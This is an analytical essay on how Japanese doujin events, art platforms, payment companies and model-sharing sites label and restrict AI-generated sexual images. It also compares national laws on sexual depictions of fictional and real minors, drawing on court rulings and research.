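Comiket's manual for August 2026 has no separate rule on AI-made works. It lets circles sell basically anything they have made themselves, except items on a list of banned goods, which includes obscene images, child pornography and serious infringements of copyright or trademarks. The manual doesn't specify how much of the work a person has to do, so it is unclear whether a book of generated pictures counts as self-made.

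Under Comiket's current manual, an AI-made comic goes through the same checks as a drawn one. The organisers could still restrict AI-made comics, because they reserve the right to decide about unusual works and can change the detailed rules from one event to the next. But Comiket also aims to accept new forms of expression as technology develops.

These checks are enough for most purposes. Once a circle has printed its generated pictures, an inspector can look at them like any others and stop the sale. AI can produce thousands of pictures overnight, but printing costs and a space 90 centimetres wide limit how many the circle can sell at an event.

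The check is much weaker when a picture looks like a photograph, because an inspector looking for uncovered genitals can't tell whether the woman in it exists, let alone whether she agreed. Comiket already requires any circle that uses a photograph in its catalogue advertisement to have permission from whoever holds the rights, including the person shown, and to state this in its application. Organisers could ask for a similar declaration about realistic sexual images inside the books. A dishonest circle could still make a false declaration, but it would have to do so under its real name.

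### People who publish modified models or generate at home

Someone who modifies an open-weight model and posts the result online is a little like a doujin circle, since both are often hobbyists and may build on other people's work. Someone who only makes pictures at home is like an artist who never shows anyone their sketchbook. The table compares them on the conditions that make event checks work.

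| Condition | Doujinshi circle | Publisher of a modified model | Person generating at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows who the maker is | Yes, the organiser | Only if the hosting site checks | Usually not |
| A finished work exists to inspect | Yes | The model does, but its future pictures don't | Only on the person's own computer |
| There are few outlets | Yes | Partly; copies can move to other sites | No outlet needed |
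| Others suffer from one person's misconduct | Yes, if the event loses its hall | Only if the whole site is at risk | Hardly at all |

The identity requirement would be the easiest to copy. A site that hosts models could ask publishers for their real names and let them use pen names in public, as Comiket does. It would have to protect those records carefully, and some harmless hobbyists would leave. Its publishers could also live almost anywhere, a problem Comiket avoids by requiring an address in Japan.

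Inspection works less well for AI image generators. Printers and event staff can check a finished comic, and a site can examine a model before listing it, but the pictures a model produces depend on how people use it. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pictures and finds none that break the rules. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million pictures made by users would include about 3,000 prohibited ones. This estimate also assumes that users make the same kinds of request as the tester, but people looking for prohibited pictures will make different ones.

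Testing is still worthwhile because it can catch a model that readily produces such pictures or that its publisher openly made for that purpose. But a site can't assume that everything an approved model makes will be acceptable. A hosted service has more control because it can check each picture before releasing it, much as event staff check a sample copy of a book.

Comiket's control over outlets is harder to reproduce. When its staff stop a book from being sold, the unsold copies stay in their boxes, but anyone who downloaded a model before a site removed it can keep using it or upload it elsewhere. Sites also aren't short of space, so they have no queue of applicants more likely to follow the rules who could take a removed uploader's place.

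Shared risk may be the biggest difference. A site whose host or payment company threatens to drop it is in roughly the same position as Comiket after 1991, and its users may start reporting one another. But most users never meet, and they can't see what others do with a model after downloading it. The same threat could also make the site remove lawful models, as it made Comiket turn away the basketball circles.

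None of the conditions holds for someone who generates pictures on their own computer and shows them to nobody. Comiket doesn't inspect drawings that stay at home, because its job is to control what people sell in the hall. That limit is reasonable for pictures of invented adults, but a classmate shown in a fake nude needs protection before anyone tries to sell the picture.

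## Applying labels through art platforms, card companies and model-sharing sites

An artist who posts a picture online doesn't need a printing company or a table at an event, so nobody inspects the work before readers see it. The website that hosts the picture has to check it. If the artist charges for the picture, card companies also influence what is allowed. Sites that distribute image models have influence before a picture is even made, because they affect what people can make at home.

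### Pixiv's R-18 setting

Pixiv, which opened in Tokyo in 2007, is a website where artists post illustrations, comics and novels, mostly in the style of manga and anime. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2024) reports that by 2023 the site held more than 100 million works and had over a billion page views a month. Pixiv allows sexually explicit drawings. At its busiest that year, it received about 200,000 new works a week, so it has artists first decide how to label their work.

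Artists who upload work to pixiv rate it as suitable for all ages, R-18, or R-18G, which is for gore. Pixiv hides R-18 works from visitors who haven't logged in and from users whose registered birthday makes them under 18. Adults can choose to hide them too. According to *R 18G*, a user-written page in pixiv Encyclopedia, anyone who finds a misrated work can report it with a button below the picture, but people disagree about where the ratings begin.

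Users enter their own birthdays, so a 15-year-old can get past this barrier as easily as an "are you 18?" button. The rating works much better for adults who would rather not see sexual pictures, because they have no reason to lie.

Each work on Pixiv can also carry up to ten free-text tags. Other users can add tags and change any that the artist hasn't locked, so readers do some of the labelling and can correct mistakes. This lets more people check a work than at Comiket, where those at neighbouring tables can see what a circle is selling.

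An artist who breaks Pixiv's rules has few protections. Under its *Service Master Terms of Use*, the company can demand changes, delete a work, restrict who sees it, expel the artist or limit the artist's payment methods, all without warning or explanation. Users agree not to object. Pixiv can hide a picture the same day, while Tokyo's designation procedure is slower but includes a hearing.

Pixiv can also apply different rules in different countries. 404 Media's *Manga Site Blocks Adult Content, But Only for US and UK Users* reports that Pixiv added restrictions in April 2024 for accounts registered in the United States and Britain. They cover deepfakes, sexualised depictions of minors and anything obscene by local standards. Pixiv's *Announcement about updates and additions to the Terms of Use* (2024) said that nothing would change for other users. This method removes less lawful work than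 Amazon's nationwide removals in the Tottori case, but it relies on users giving their true country.

### A separate tag for AI works

AI-made images appeared in Japan's adult shops within weeks of image generators reaching the public. Automaton West's *Japanese porn site sees large influx of AI-generated art* (2022) reports that 32 of the 54 illustration collections released on FANZA, a large adult site, on 12 October 2022 were listed as AI-made. The count came from one user and covers one day. FANZA made an "AI-Generated" tag compulsory and told sellers to name the AI service they had used, so that buyers would know what they were getting.

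Pixiv took a similar approach. In a policy statement on 20 October, Pixiv (2022) said it had no plans to ban AI works completely and compared AI to earlier aids such as drawing software and 3D tools. Eleven days later it introduced a setting for works in which AI had done all or most of the production.

People posting work on Pixiv state whether it is AI-generated, and Pixiv labels it if it is. Pixiv's *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work* (2022) explains that viewers see AI works by default but can choose "Display fewer". Pixiv also ranks AI works separately so that they don't lower the rankings of drawn works.

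A sexual picture from an image generator needs both an AI tag, which describes how it was made, and an R-18 tag, which describes who should see it. Adding the AI tag does not make age restrictions more effective.

The AI tag is also harder to check. A moderator can usually see whether a picture is explicit, but may not be able to tell whether software did "most" of the work, particularly if the artist painted over the result. In May 2023 Pixiv gave itself the power to add the tag when it had objective grounds, including how the account behaved. Websites could also set the tag automatically by reading the machine-readable marks that the EU now requires from AI providers, but people who run open-weight models at home may be able to avoid the marks.

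### Limits on selling AI works

The tags were the main rule for selling AI works for about half a year. DLsite, an online shop for doujin comics, games and other digital works, set criteria for AI works in February 2023. In May it suspended sales of comics, illustrations, videos and creators' materials made mainly with AI, a step it called temporary, according to Automaton West's *Doujin store DLsite temporarily suspends sales of AI-generated content* (2023). Games, novels and works that used AI only in part stayed on sale.

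The same month, Pixiv closed two of its paid services to AI works but left BOOTH, its online shop, open to them. From 29 May, artists could no longer accept commissions for AI works through Pixiv Requests, according to Pixiv's notice (2023). Pixiv also banned AI works from FANBOX, where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. Offenders faced warnings, hidden posts and suspended accounts, according to a Pixiv statement that Lada reproduced for the games site Siliconera. People could still post AI works on Pixiv itself if they tagged them.

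Most of this came from artists' complaints that people were using AI to copy their styles. The new terms banned repeatedly imitating a particular person's work, likeness or voice, and distributing models or tools that help others do so. A ban on sales meets the artists' objection fairly well because it removes much of the profit from copying, but it also stops artists from selling original pictures they generate with AI.

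The same update, which Pixiv (2023) published on 31 May, prohibited sexual depictions of minors realistic enough to pass for photographs. Pixiv also banned photorealistic sexual images generally. In late June the BBC reported that sellers of AI-made child abuse images had been advertising them on Pixiv, and Pixiv pointed to the rule it had just introduced.

In April 2024 Pixiv went further and banned all photorealistic images, sexual or not, from its illustration and comics pages. Pixiv (2024) explained that some pictures looked innocent on their own but were sexual in context, including realistic pictures of children in swimwear. Others could be mistaken for news photos, such as pictures of a politician being arrested. Moderators had already been removing such pictures without a clear rule to cite.

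Under this ban, moderators only have to decide whether a picture looks like a photograph. They don't have to decide whether the person in it is real, the question that gives AI providers the most trouble. Pixiv loses little by the ban because most of its users came for drawings, but a general-purpose image generator could hardly give up photographic pictures altogether.

Hyperrealist painters asked whether the ban applied to them, and Pixiv said it didn't. But it refused to publish its exact criteria, in case people tested the limits. That reason is sensible, but painters still have no way to know how realistic their work can be before the ban applies.

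### What AI works did to Pixiv

Because Pixiv labels AI works and hosts them alongside drawn ones, Wei and Tyson could measure what happened when AI works arrived. They collected every publicly available work posted between 1 January 2022 and 5 January 2024, about 15.2 million from roughly 937,000 accounts. Posters had tagged about 2.5 million of these, or 16.2%, as AI-generated. The researchers also tracked how views and bookmarks built up each day on one week's works from May 2023.

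New works on Pixiv rose from a peak of about 130,000 a week in October 2022 to about 200,000 in May 2023, then fell by around 10% after the site tightened its rules. Drawn works also fell, which the study attributes to artists leaving in protest at the misuse of AI.

The share of works rated R-18 rose from about 20% to more than 30%, and by December 2023 over half of them were AI-generated. A rough calculation suggests that people were posting about as many hand-drawn R-18 works as before. Twenty per cent of 130,000 works a week is 26,000. Thirty per cent of 180,000, the approximate weekly level after the fall, is 54,000, and a little under half of those, again about 26,000, were hand-drawn. On these figures, image generators roughly doubled the amount of sexual work that Pixiv had to keep from minors.

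Viewers' reactions were mixed. In 2023 AI works received about 20% of views, roughly eight percentage points less than their share of new works, and only 12% of comments. But in April they received 32% of bookmarks, so some users clearly wanted them. A typical AI work got more views than a typical drawn one, but among the most popular works, at the 99th percentile, drawn works had three times as many views as AI works.

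Individual accounts uploaded fewer AI works than feared. The median AI poster had uploaded five works and the median human artist four. But AI posters more often uploaded in batches, with 55% of their works appearing on the same day as their previous one, compared with 20% of drawn works.

AI creators were also keener to sell their work. Before the FANBOX ban, 16.4% of AI works linked to a FANBOX page, compared with 5% of drawn works. The figure for AI works was 9% over the whole period from November 2022, so it must have dropped sharply after the ban. Wei and Tyson also link the ban to the fall in new AI works. Closing a sales channel seems to have reduced how much people posted, even on a free site that still accepted their work.

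All these figures depend on people tagging their own works honestly. An untagged AI picture counts as a drawing, so the true AI share was probably higher. The error may have grown after May 2023, because anyone who still wanted to earn money through FANBOX then had a reason to leave the tag off. The study measured what people posted, so it can't show whether more minors saw sexual work.

Wei and Tyson found that long-established accounts stayed about as active as before. A newer paper, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), examined established artists who didn't adopt AI as a main tool and found worse effects. Illustrators among them posted significantly less after a well-known image generator launched, while comic artists, who need a consistent style from panel to panel, were less affected. Illustrators also lost bookmarks, and those who drew the characters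 most popular with AI users cut back the most.

The illustrators most exposed to AI also began avoiding the tags that were common on AI works. Tags help people find or filter out particular subjects, so they become less useful when artists choose them to escape competition.

### How card companies came to set rules

Card companies rarely deal with websites directly. A payment processor handles a site's transactions and a bank receives the money for it, and both have to follow the card company's rules. If they drop the site, it loses most of its foreign customers and many Japanese ones, even if everything it sells is legal.

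*Mastercardの表現規制の原因となる規約*, a page of personal notes by 基素, quotes Mastercard's rule as banning the sale of any image that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". The rule's examples include non-consensual sexual behaviour and the sexual exploitation of a minor, and it also covers anything else Mastercard finds unacceptable. Much of Japan's 18+ comics trade depends on whether the rule applies to fiction. 基素 points out that the text doesn't specify this, unlike Visa's rule.

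Card companies have reason to keep a wide margin of safety, both to protect their reputations and because they might be liable for what a website sells. In July 2022 a US federal court refused to release Visa from a lawsuit against MindGeek, then the owner of Pornhub. The plaintiffs argued that Visa was complicit in MindGeek's actions, partly because customers had used its cards to buy advertising on MindGeek's sites. Visa's chief executive strongly disagreed with the decision in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (Kelly, 2022).

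Four months later Pixiv rewrote its terms for anything users sold or promoted. It said it had found images of real people that broke its own terms and the card companies' guidelines, and in some cases the law. Automaton West's *pixiv defines what their ban against offensive or illegal content actually means* (2022) describes two levels of response. Pixiv would delete real or highly realistic images in the banned categories, and any others where it couldn't rule out a real victim. It could demand changes to other works after reviewing their titles and tags as well as the pictures, and would hide the works in the meantime.

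The banned categories closely resemble the examples in Mastercard's rule. But Pixiv concentrated on real and realistic images, which protected people who might have been harmed and did not restrict most drawings. The article concluded that artists would probably not lose much freedom. That was a fair reading of the 2022 terms, but Pixiv's enforcement four years later went well beyond realistic images.

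### The doujin shops lose their cards

DLsite tried to satisfy the card companies by rewording the labels on its works, but failed, and on 3 April 2024 it stopped taking Visa and Mastercard. American Express followed a day later, leaving only the Japanese brand JCB, according to Automaton West's *Adult content platform DLsite disables Visa/Mastercard payment* (2024). Rewording a label can make a work harder for readers to identify without changing the work, so the attempt might have made DLsite's labelling worse even if the card companies had accepted it.

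By December 2024, the Japanese sites Melonbooks, Toranoana, Fantia and FANZA had also lost at least one major card each, according to Anime News Network (2024). Manga Library Z, an archive of out-of-print comics, shut down after losing almost every way to take payment, as Automaton West's *Visa Japan’s CEO says disabling card payment for legal adult content is* reports. Its older comics went offline along with whatever the payment companies had objected to. Sites for women also lost payment options, including the adult section of an audio-drama shop.

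Cietan Kitney, who heads Visa's Japanese subsidiary, said that month that Visa wanted people to be able to use its cards for legal purchases, but sometimes had to refuse to "protect the brand". This is a commercial standard, and a shop can't meet it by proving it obeys the law.

It is often unclear who made each decision. One platform learned from its payment agency that it would lose two card brands as payment options but never heard why, Automaton West reports. Taro Yamada, a member of Japan's upper house who campaigns for freedom of expression, reportedly asked Visa about this in 2024. Visa told him that it did not judge content or issue lists of banned words, according to *Banks finally forgive industry H* (2024) from Anime News Etoile, a fan blog and therefore a weak source. If the account is right, the word lists probably came from banks, processors or the websites themselves, each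 guessing what the next company in the payment chain would tolerate.

Yamada treated the matter as regulation from the start. Slides from Yamada's office (2022), *表現の自由 緊急案件続出⁉*, dated the day Pixiv announced its new terms, list those terms under the heading "credit card regulation problem". In August 2025 Yamada brought card brands, banks, processors, shops and government agencies together to discuss the issue, and former prime minister Fumio Kishida spoke, according to Anime Corner. In Automaton West's *Credit card companies’ censorship of video games is thriving on people’s lack*, Zenko Kurishita, another politician critical of the card companies, says the most dangerous part is the "invisible" way the rules work.

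Kurishita's point is strong. Tokyo publishes its designations and its advisory council's minutes, and Takarajimasha could challenge the system in court, though it lost. But a shop that loses the ability to take card payments may not know which work caused the problem, so it can't correct the mistake or contest the decision.

The government has been reluctant to step in. In October 2026, Kurishita and affected creators told the Financial Services Agency, which regulates banks, about a related problem: banks were refusing customers who earn money from adult games. The agency reportedly said that selling such games shouldn't be sufficient grounds for refusal, but that it didn't consider the problem widespread enough to act on (Amber V, 2026, *Japan Financial Services Agency reportedly says selling adult games alone shouldn’t be*).

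DLsite has partly worked around the suspension of international credit card payments. In October 2025 it launched a payment method with a Japanese digital bank, according to Automaton West's *Japanese game and comic platform DLsite launches its own payment alternative*. A year later customers were spending more than $630,000 a month through it, and DLsite's parent company had issued its own JCB card, as Amber V (2026) reports in *DLsite's direct payment alternative sees steady adoption following international credit card suspensions*. The spending figure doesn't measure how much of the lost trade has returned. Customers abroad probably benefit least because they are less likely to have a Japanese bank account.

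### When the label itself costs money

Around 25 September 2026, FANBOX suddenly hid large numbers of posts. Pixiv told artists that payment processors had raised problems. Artists concluded that FANBOX was searching titles for forbidden words and doing it badly. In *再び浮上した「クレカ表現規制問題」*, the manga artist Sadataro (2026) reports that a ban on the Japanese abbreviation for "Lolita" apparently also caught the words for "calorie" and "celery", which contain the same characters. Works that weren't explicit were flagged for words such as "organs" and "corpse".

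A word search costs little to run and can cover years of old posts overnight, but it checks descriptions instead of pictures. It also penalises artists who describe their work plainly, as Comiket requires its circles to do. If a frank description can get a post removed, artists will write vaguer ones, and readers will have less warning about the content.

Two months later FANBOX stopped accepting Mastercard for creators whose pages carry the R-18 setting. *「pixivFANBOX」、成人向けクリエイターへの支援でMastercardの取り扱いを終了* (鬼火, 2026) reports that the change took effect on 25 November and that fans who don't switch to another payment method lose their subscriptions at the renewal in early December. Creators with an all-ages setting can still receive direct Mastercard payments in most places. But fans who had linked a Mastercard to PayPal can no longer use it there to pay any creator, including those who make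 all-ages work. Visa, American Express and JCB still worked when Amber V (2026) wrote *pixiv FANBOX partially discontinues Mastercard support*.

FANBOX's labels let the site keep Mastercard for all-ages creators and lose it only for R-18 ones. But they also gave artists a new reason not to label mildly sexual work, since choosing the all-ages setting lets them keep Mastercard, much as publishers of borderline magazines left off the 18+ mark to stay in convenience stores. Minors would then see work that the artist might otherwise have labelled.

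### Sites that share image models

Model-sharing sites let people publish open-weight models, and smaller add-ons that adapt them, for others to download. Civitai, one of the best known, also shows images made with them. Unlike similar sites, it lets users offer payment for specific AI-made material through "bounties", a system described in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). The operators of such a market can read requests before anyone fulfils them, which printers and doujin event organisers cannot do.

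In May 2025 Civitai announced that its card processor was dropping it because it would not remove adult AI material. That month it also banned models and pictures depicting real people, saying that prospective payment companies required this. The ban targets a tool for making non-consensual intimate imagery, and it went further than most laws did at the time. But the processor's broader objection to adult material also covers pictures of invented adults, which are lawful in most countries.

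There is less public evidence about how card companies have treated model-sharing sites in 2026. The visible pressure that year fell mainly on finished artwork at FANBOX, where a processor can identify a particular post. A model is harder to judge than a post. A site can remove a model that carries a real woman's name or shows her face in its sample pictures, but a general-purpose one may look harmless and still produce a fake nude from a supplied photograph.

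Payment pressure also has little effect on free downloads, because people who give models away don't need to accept card payments. Cutting off payments can make a site change its rules or close, but the files may well reappear on another site with fewer staff and no subscription income to lose.

The table compares what each company knows with what it can do.

| Company | What it can see | What it can do | Lawful work at risk |
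|---|---|---|---|
| Art platform | The picture, its tags and the account's history | Change a label, hide a work or expel the artist | Photorealistic art; works with a flagged word in the title |
| Card company or processor | The seller, the amount and whatever the public can see on the site | Refuse payments to a shop or a whole category | Everything a shop sells, including all-ages work |
| Model-sharing site | The model, its description, sample pictures and any paid requests | Remove the model or ban its publisher | General-purpose models and the lawful pictures people make with them |

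The card company has the most power over a shop, even though it usually knows the least about individual pictures. Japanese wholesalers had similar power over magazines under the 1965 paper-band rule, but publishers knew what would trigger the rule and how to return to normal treatment.

Card companies could similarly publish what they require, name the works that break the rule and give the site a fixed time to respond. They could also accept an 18+ label backed by a real age check as sufficient for drawings of invented adults. Providers of hosted image generators would then have a reason to label sexual output accurately. At present, what happened at FANBOX gives providers that sell subscriptions a reason to leave the label off or refuse sexual requests entirely.

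## Sexual depictions of minors under labelling and under prohibition

Adults in Japan can legally buy sexual comics about fictional minors. Fictional minors here are drawn or generated characters who appear or are said to be under 18 and are not based on a real child. These comics carry the same 18+ label as other sexual comics, and their publishers must comply with Article 175, the obscenity law. In Britain and Canada, owning the same comics can be a crime.

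The laws differ mainly because they have different purposes. Japan's child pornography law protects the child in the picture, so it applies only if the child is real. Countries that prohibit drawings are more concerned about what such pictures might lead people to do, or consider them unacceptable in themselves.

### "Pictures" and the 1999 law

At a 1996 congress in Stockholm on the sexual exploitation of children, delegates criticised Japan over men who bought sex from children in poorer Asian countries and over the large amount of child pornography produced in Japan. Women in both houses of parliament then began work on a bill, according to the history by the publishers' associations.

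Publishers objected to the bill's definition of child pornography and to its penalties, which were heavier than those under Article 175. In March 1999 the cross-party group behind the bill published a revised draft and met the Publishing Ethics Council. The magazine publishers' association still thought officials could stretch the definition to regulate ordinary publishing. The sponsors removed "pictures" from the bill's examples of child pornography, and the law took effect that November.

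Even after the change, a drawing of a real child can still fall under the law, which covers photographs, electronic records and any other medium that depicts a child. In March 2000 the ethics council sent bookshops its own guidelines on the law. By then Kinokuniya had removed lawful manga by mistake.

### Tokyo's "non-existent youths"

In early 2010 Tokyo's government proposed extending its youth ordinance to "non-existent youths", characters whom a reader would take to be under 18 from details such as their stated age, clothes or school year. The proposal would have let the city designate works that approvingly presented sexual conduct involving such characters.

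Adults could still have bought such a work, so the dispute was about how far Tokyo's age restrictions should reach, although many artists feared the change would lead to censorship.

In a statement of 17 March 2010, the ethics council objected that comic characters often look younger than their stated age or have no clear age. It argued that officials would have to rely on their own judgement, which could lead to the suppression of authors and publishers. The council also criticised the proposal for borrowing a definition from the child pornography law while parliament was still debating it, and for addressing possession before national law did.

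The assembly rejected the proposal in June but passed a reworded one in December. The new text covers drawn and animated works that "unjustifiably glorify or exaggerate" sexual acts that would be crimes in real life, or sexual acts between close relatives. It doesn't mention the characters' ages. The restrictions on sales to minors took effect in July 2011.

Under the clause, officials no longer have to guess a character's age, but it can also apply to works about adults, and the word "unjustifiably" still leaves much to their judgement. The city has rarely used the clause. The first title it restricted under it was the Kindle bestseller that Amazon removed in 2014. Publishers may have avoided the clause by labelling more of their books, so the small number of designations doesn't show that the clause had no effect.

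### The 2014 ban on possession

Until 2014, national law did not punish people for keeping child pornography for their own use. Parliament made possession for sexual purposes a crime that June and gave owners a year to dispose of the material before penalties applied.

An earlier version of the bill, submitted in 2013, would also have required the government to study whether comics, animation and computer graphics resembling child pornography contributed to crimes against children. Publishers and artists feared that the study would lead to a ban, and the sponsors dropped the study. This protected artists from a possible ban, but Japan lost a chance to gather evidence on a question both sides still argue about.

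### Computer graphics made from photographs

In 2013 police arrested a graphic designer from Gifu who had made computer graphics from photographs of real children. The photographs came from books first published between 1982 and 1984. The Japan Times (2016) reports that the designer made the graphics in 2009 and sold them to three people for a total of 4,410 yen.

Police were worried that collectors were turning to computer graphics to get around the law, according to a press report reposted by the blog Visual Anthropology of Japan. A senior Tokyo officer said police would keep making arrests over such images if they could prove the images were modelled on actual children.

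That proof was difficult to obtain. Prosecutors charged the designer over 34 images, but the Tokyo District Court found that only three depicted a real child. In March 2016 it gave the designer a suspended one-year prison sentence and a fine of 300,000 yen. The High Court removed the prison sentence the following January but kept the fine. Sherman (2017), in *Japan's 1st CG Child 'Pornography' Defendant Sentenced to 300,000-Yen Fine After Appeal*, reports that the presiding judge accepted that a faithful, recognisable computer image of a real child is child pornography, but thought that images from such old photographs presumably infringed no child's rights.

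The designer's lawyers, who included Comiket adviser Takashi Yamaguchi, argued that the law applied only if the person in the picture was under 18 when the designer made it. According to a commentary by the law professor Masahide Maeda, they also argued that a computer-made image was not a "photograph" under the law.

On 27 January 2020, the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the final appeal in *2017 (A) 242*. It held that the law applies only to images of a real child, but that it applies even if the child has grown up by the time someone makes the image. In a concurring opinion, Justice Atsushi Yamaguchi explained that recording a sexual image of a real child is itself exploitation and that showing it to others can add to the harm. He added that people keep their interest in not being exploited this way after they turn 18.

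The decision can apply to AI images because how the picture was made doesn't matter. It also leaves a wholly invented child outside the 1999 law, however realistic the image. Prosecutors in this case could match the graphics to particular photographs in old books, but an image generator learns from so many pictures that its output may have no single source photograph.

### Law in Britain, Canada and the EU

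Japan is unusual among rich democracies in allowing sexual drawings of minors. ChildFund Japan's *児童ポルノからCSAM（児童性的虐待画像）へ* (2024), a presentation by a charity that campaigns for stricter law, compares the G7 countries and lists sexual drawings and lifelike computer images of minors as illegal in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy, and both as legal in Japan.

The comparison is broadly right but omits important distinctions. Germany, for example, bans distributing sexual drawings of minors but punishes possession only if the material shows real or realistic events.

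| | Drawings of fictional minors | Realistic generated images | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Outside the 1999 law; Article 175 limits distribution | Same, unless the image depicts a real child | Article 175 does not cover private drawing |
| England and Wales | Crime to possess "prohibited images" | Same offences as for photographs | Defences such as a legitimate reason |
| Canada | Crime | Crime | Legitimate purpose without undue risk to minors; some private works |
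| EU | National law decides | Members must treat realistic images as child pornography | Members may exempt some images kept solely for private use |
| US | Crime if obscene | Crime if obscene, or if it shows an identifiable real child | Seventh Circuit protects possession of obscene images at home if no real child is involved |

British law treats sexual images of minors differently depending on whether they look like photographs. Making one that does carries up to ten years in prison, even if a computer generated it. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 added an offence of possessing other "prohibited images", including drawings, with a maximum of three years. The offence covers a drawing only if it is pornographic, is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and shows something listed in the Act.

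Canadian law covers any sexual visual representation of a person who is "depicted as" under 18. In the 2001 case *R. v. Sharpe*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that this includes drawings of imaginary people. It upheld most of the law but protected material that people create alone and keep only for their own use. It also held that Parliament could act on a "reasoned apprehension" of harm without scientific proof.

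The definition in the EU's 2011 directive, which the AI Act's ban also uses, covers realistic sexual images of children but leaves manga-style drawings to national governments.

### The American cases

US law depends on Supreme Court rulings about obscenity, private possession and real victims. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protected people who keep obscene material at home. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban the distribution of sexual images of real children, even if the images weren't obscene, because making and circulating them harms the children. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states ban possession of those images, even at home.

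In 1996 the US Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to computer images that only appeared to show minors. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made with a real child. The ruling left in place a separate ban on altered photographs of real children, since those images affect the children's interests.

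Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene depictions of minors that expressly covers drawings and applies even if the minor doesn't exist. Under the usual American test, a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. In 2010 a federal court in Iowa sentenced a collector of Japanese comics to six months in prison after he pleaded guilty under this law.

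In the most important recent case, prosecutors accuse an engineer of using an open-weight model to make obscene images of minors and of sending some to a child. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the 25 August ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Prosecutors accepted that the charged images showed no actual child. The court held that *Stanley* protected possession of those images at home and upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of transferring them to a minor.

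Prosecutors had argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because the computer and the downloaded software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. But they had "some misgivings" about following the 2002 ruling now that the technology had changed so much. Two of the three wrote separately that the Supreme Court should give more guidance.

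In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit also upheld a conviction over drawn images. Seaton argued that the obscenity law couldn't apply to anime images because they depicted no real children. The court answered that the Constitution does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

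The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the Eighth Circuit case concerned receiving obscene images, while the Seventh Circuit considered only keeping them at home. The Supreme Court has never recognised a right to import or transport obscene material, so the Seventh Circuit's 2026 ruling is little help to a hosted service, which has to send its images to customers.

### Arguments for a labelled market and for a ban

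Supporters of Japan's approach argue that nobody has to hurt a child to draw a picture, reasoning that the US Supreme Court accepted in 2002. The argument doesn't apply to an altered photograph of a real child, and it is weaker for an image generator trained on images of abuse. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand confirmed images of child abuse through links in a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The children in those images were harmed, whatever a generated picture shows. But this objection concerns how developers train a model, so it is not a reason to ban hand-drawn comics.

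Artists also object that a drawn character has no real age to check. British law tells courts to treat a character as a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some of the character's features are adult. A jury can apply this test, but an artist can't be sure beforehand what the jury will decide. Defences for serious or legitimate work have a similar weakness, because an artist may have to rely on them after an arrest. A ban limited to realistic images, like Pixiv's 2023 rule, avoids the question of age for most comics but not for photorealistic pictures of young-looking adults.

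Supporters of a wider ban argue that repeated exposure may make sexual abuse of children seem normal. Their argument doesn't depend on most viewers offending, because even a small increase in risk across many viewers could lead to real abuse. In 2002 the US Supreme Court required a much stronger and more direct link between the images and abuse, while Canada's Supreme Court accepted a reasonable fear of harm. The courts reached different answers largely because they disagreed about who should bear the burden when the evidence is uncertain.

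The argument about grooming has firmer factual support. The Seventh Circuit accepted that abusers use obscene images to groom children, and Congress found in 1996 that computer-made images carried the same risk. An 18+ label doesn't prevent this, since an adult can buy a work lawfully and then show it to a child. Opponents of a ban reply that the law should punish the person who approaches the child. The Seventh Circuit case involved a charge of sending obscene material to a minor, which punishes that person without banning possession by everyone else.

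American prosecutors have also argued that banning virtual images would shrink the market for real ones. The Supreme Court found this implausible because, if the two were interchangeable, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children. The Court assumed that buyers would accept a substitute. But some buyers may specifically want images of real abuse, in which case virtual images would not replace those images and would not necessarily increase demand for them.

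AI has most strengthened the argument that generated images hinder investigations. Police who can't tell a generated image from a photograph may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist instead of a real child who needs help. Defendants can also claim that images of real abuse came from a generator. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that if technology made the existing laws impossible to enforce, the government might have a strong reason to restrict a narrow category of otherwise lawful images. The two concurring judges in the 2026 case cited experts who think technology may already have done so.

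In 2002, a majority of the US Supreme Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. That principle still binds American courts, but other countries can decide differently. The difficulty investigators have in telling real images from generated ones mainly justifies restricting images that look like photographs. Nobody will mistake an ordinary manga drawing for evidence of a crime, so a country could ban realistic images for this reason and still let adults buy labelled comics.

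### What research on effects can show

The evidence on whether fictional images lead to abuse is thin. The Seventh Circuit reviewed some of the research in its 2026 ruling and called the results inconclusive.

It cited a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, which found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had also engaged in aggravating conduct, a category that includes sexual abuse of children, before or at the same time. But the study covered only convicted people and had no comparison group of viewers who were never caught. Some had committed the other conduct first, so the images can't have caused it in their case. Most of the cases involved images of real children, which may attract different people from those who read comics.

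The Commission's 2012 report concluded that most research at the time did not show that viewing child pornography caused people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. It also cited research finding that how often offenders used pornography did not predict reoffending among those already assessed as low-risk. Neither finding rules out an effect on people at higher risk.

In a 2009 study that the court also cited, Williams and colleagues asked male students about their sexual fantasies and behaviour. The two were related, but a survey at one point in time can't show which came first. The researchers noted that a third factor, such as sex drive, might cause both. Such surveys also depend on people admitting to embarrassing or illegal conduct.

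Opponents of a ban often cite Japan's crime figures. In a 1999 study, Milton Diamond and Ayako Uchiyama found that reported rapes in Japan fell by about two-thirds between 1972 and 1995, while pornography became much easier to obtain. This is hard to reconcile with pornography having a large harmful effect on the whole population. But policing, willingness to report and other factors also changed over those years, and the study did not isolate material about fictional minors.

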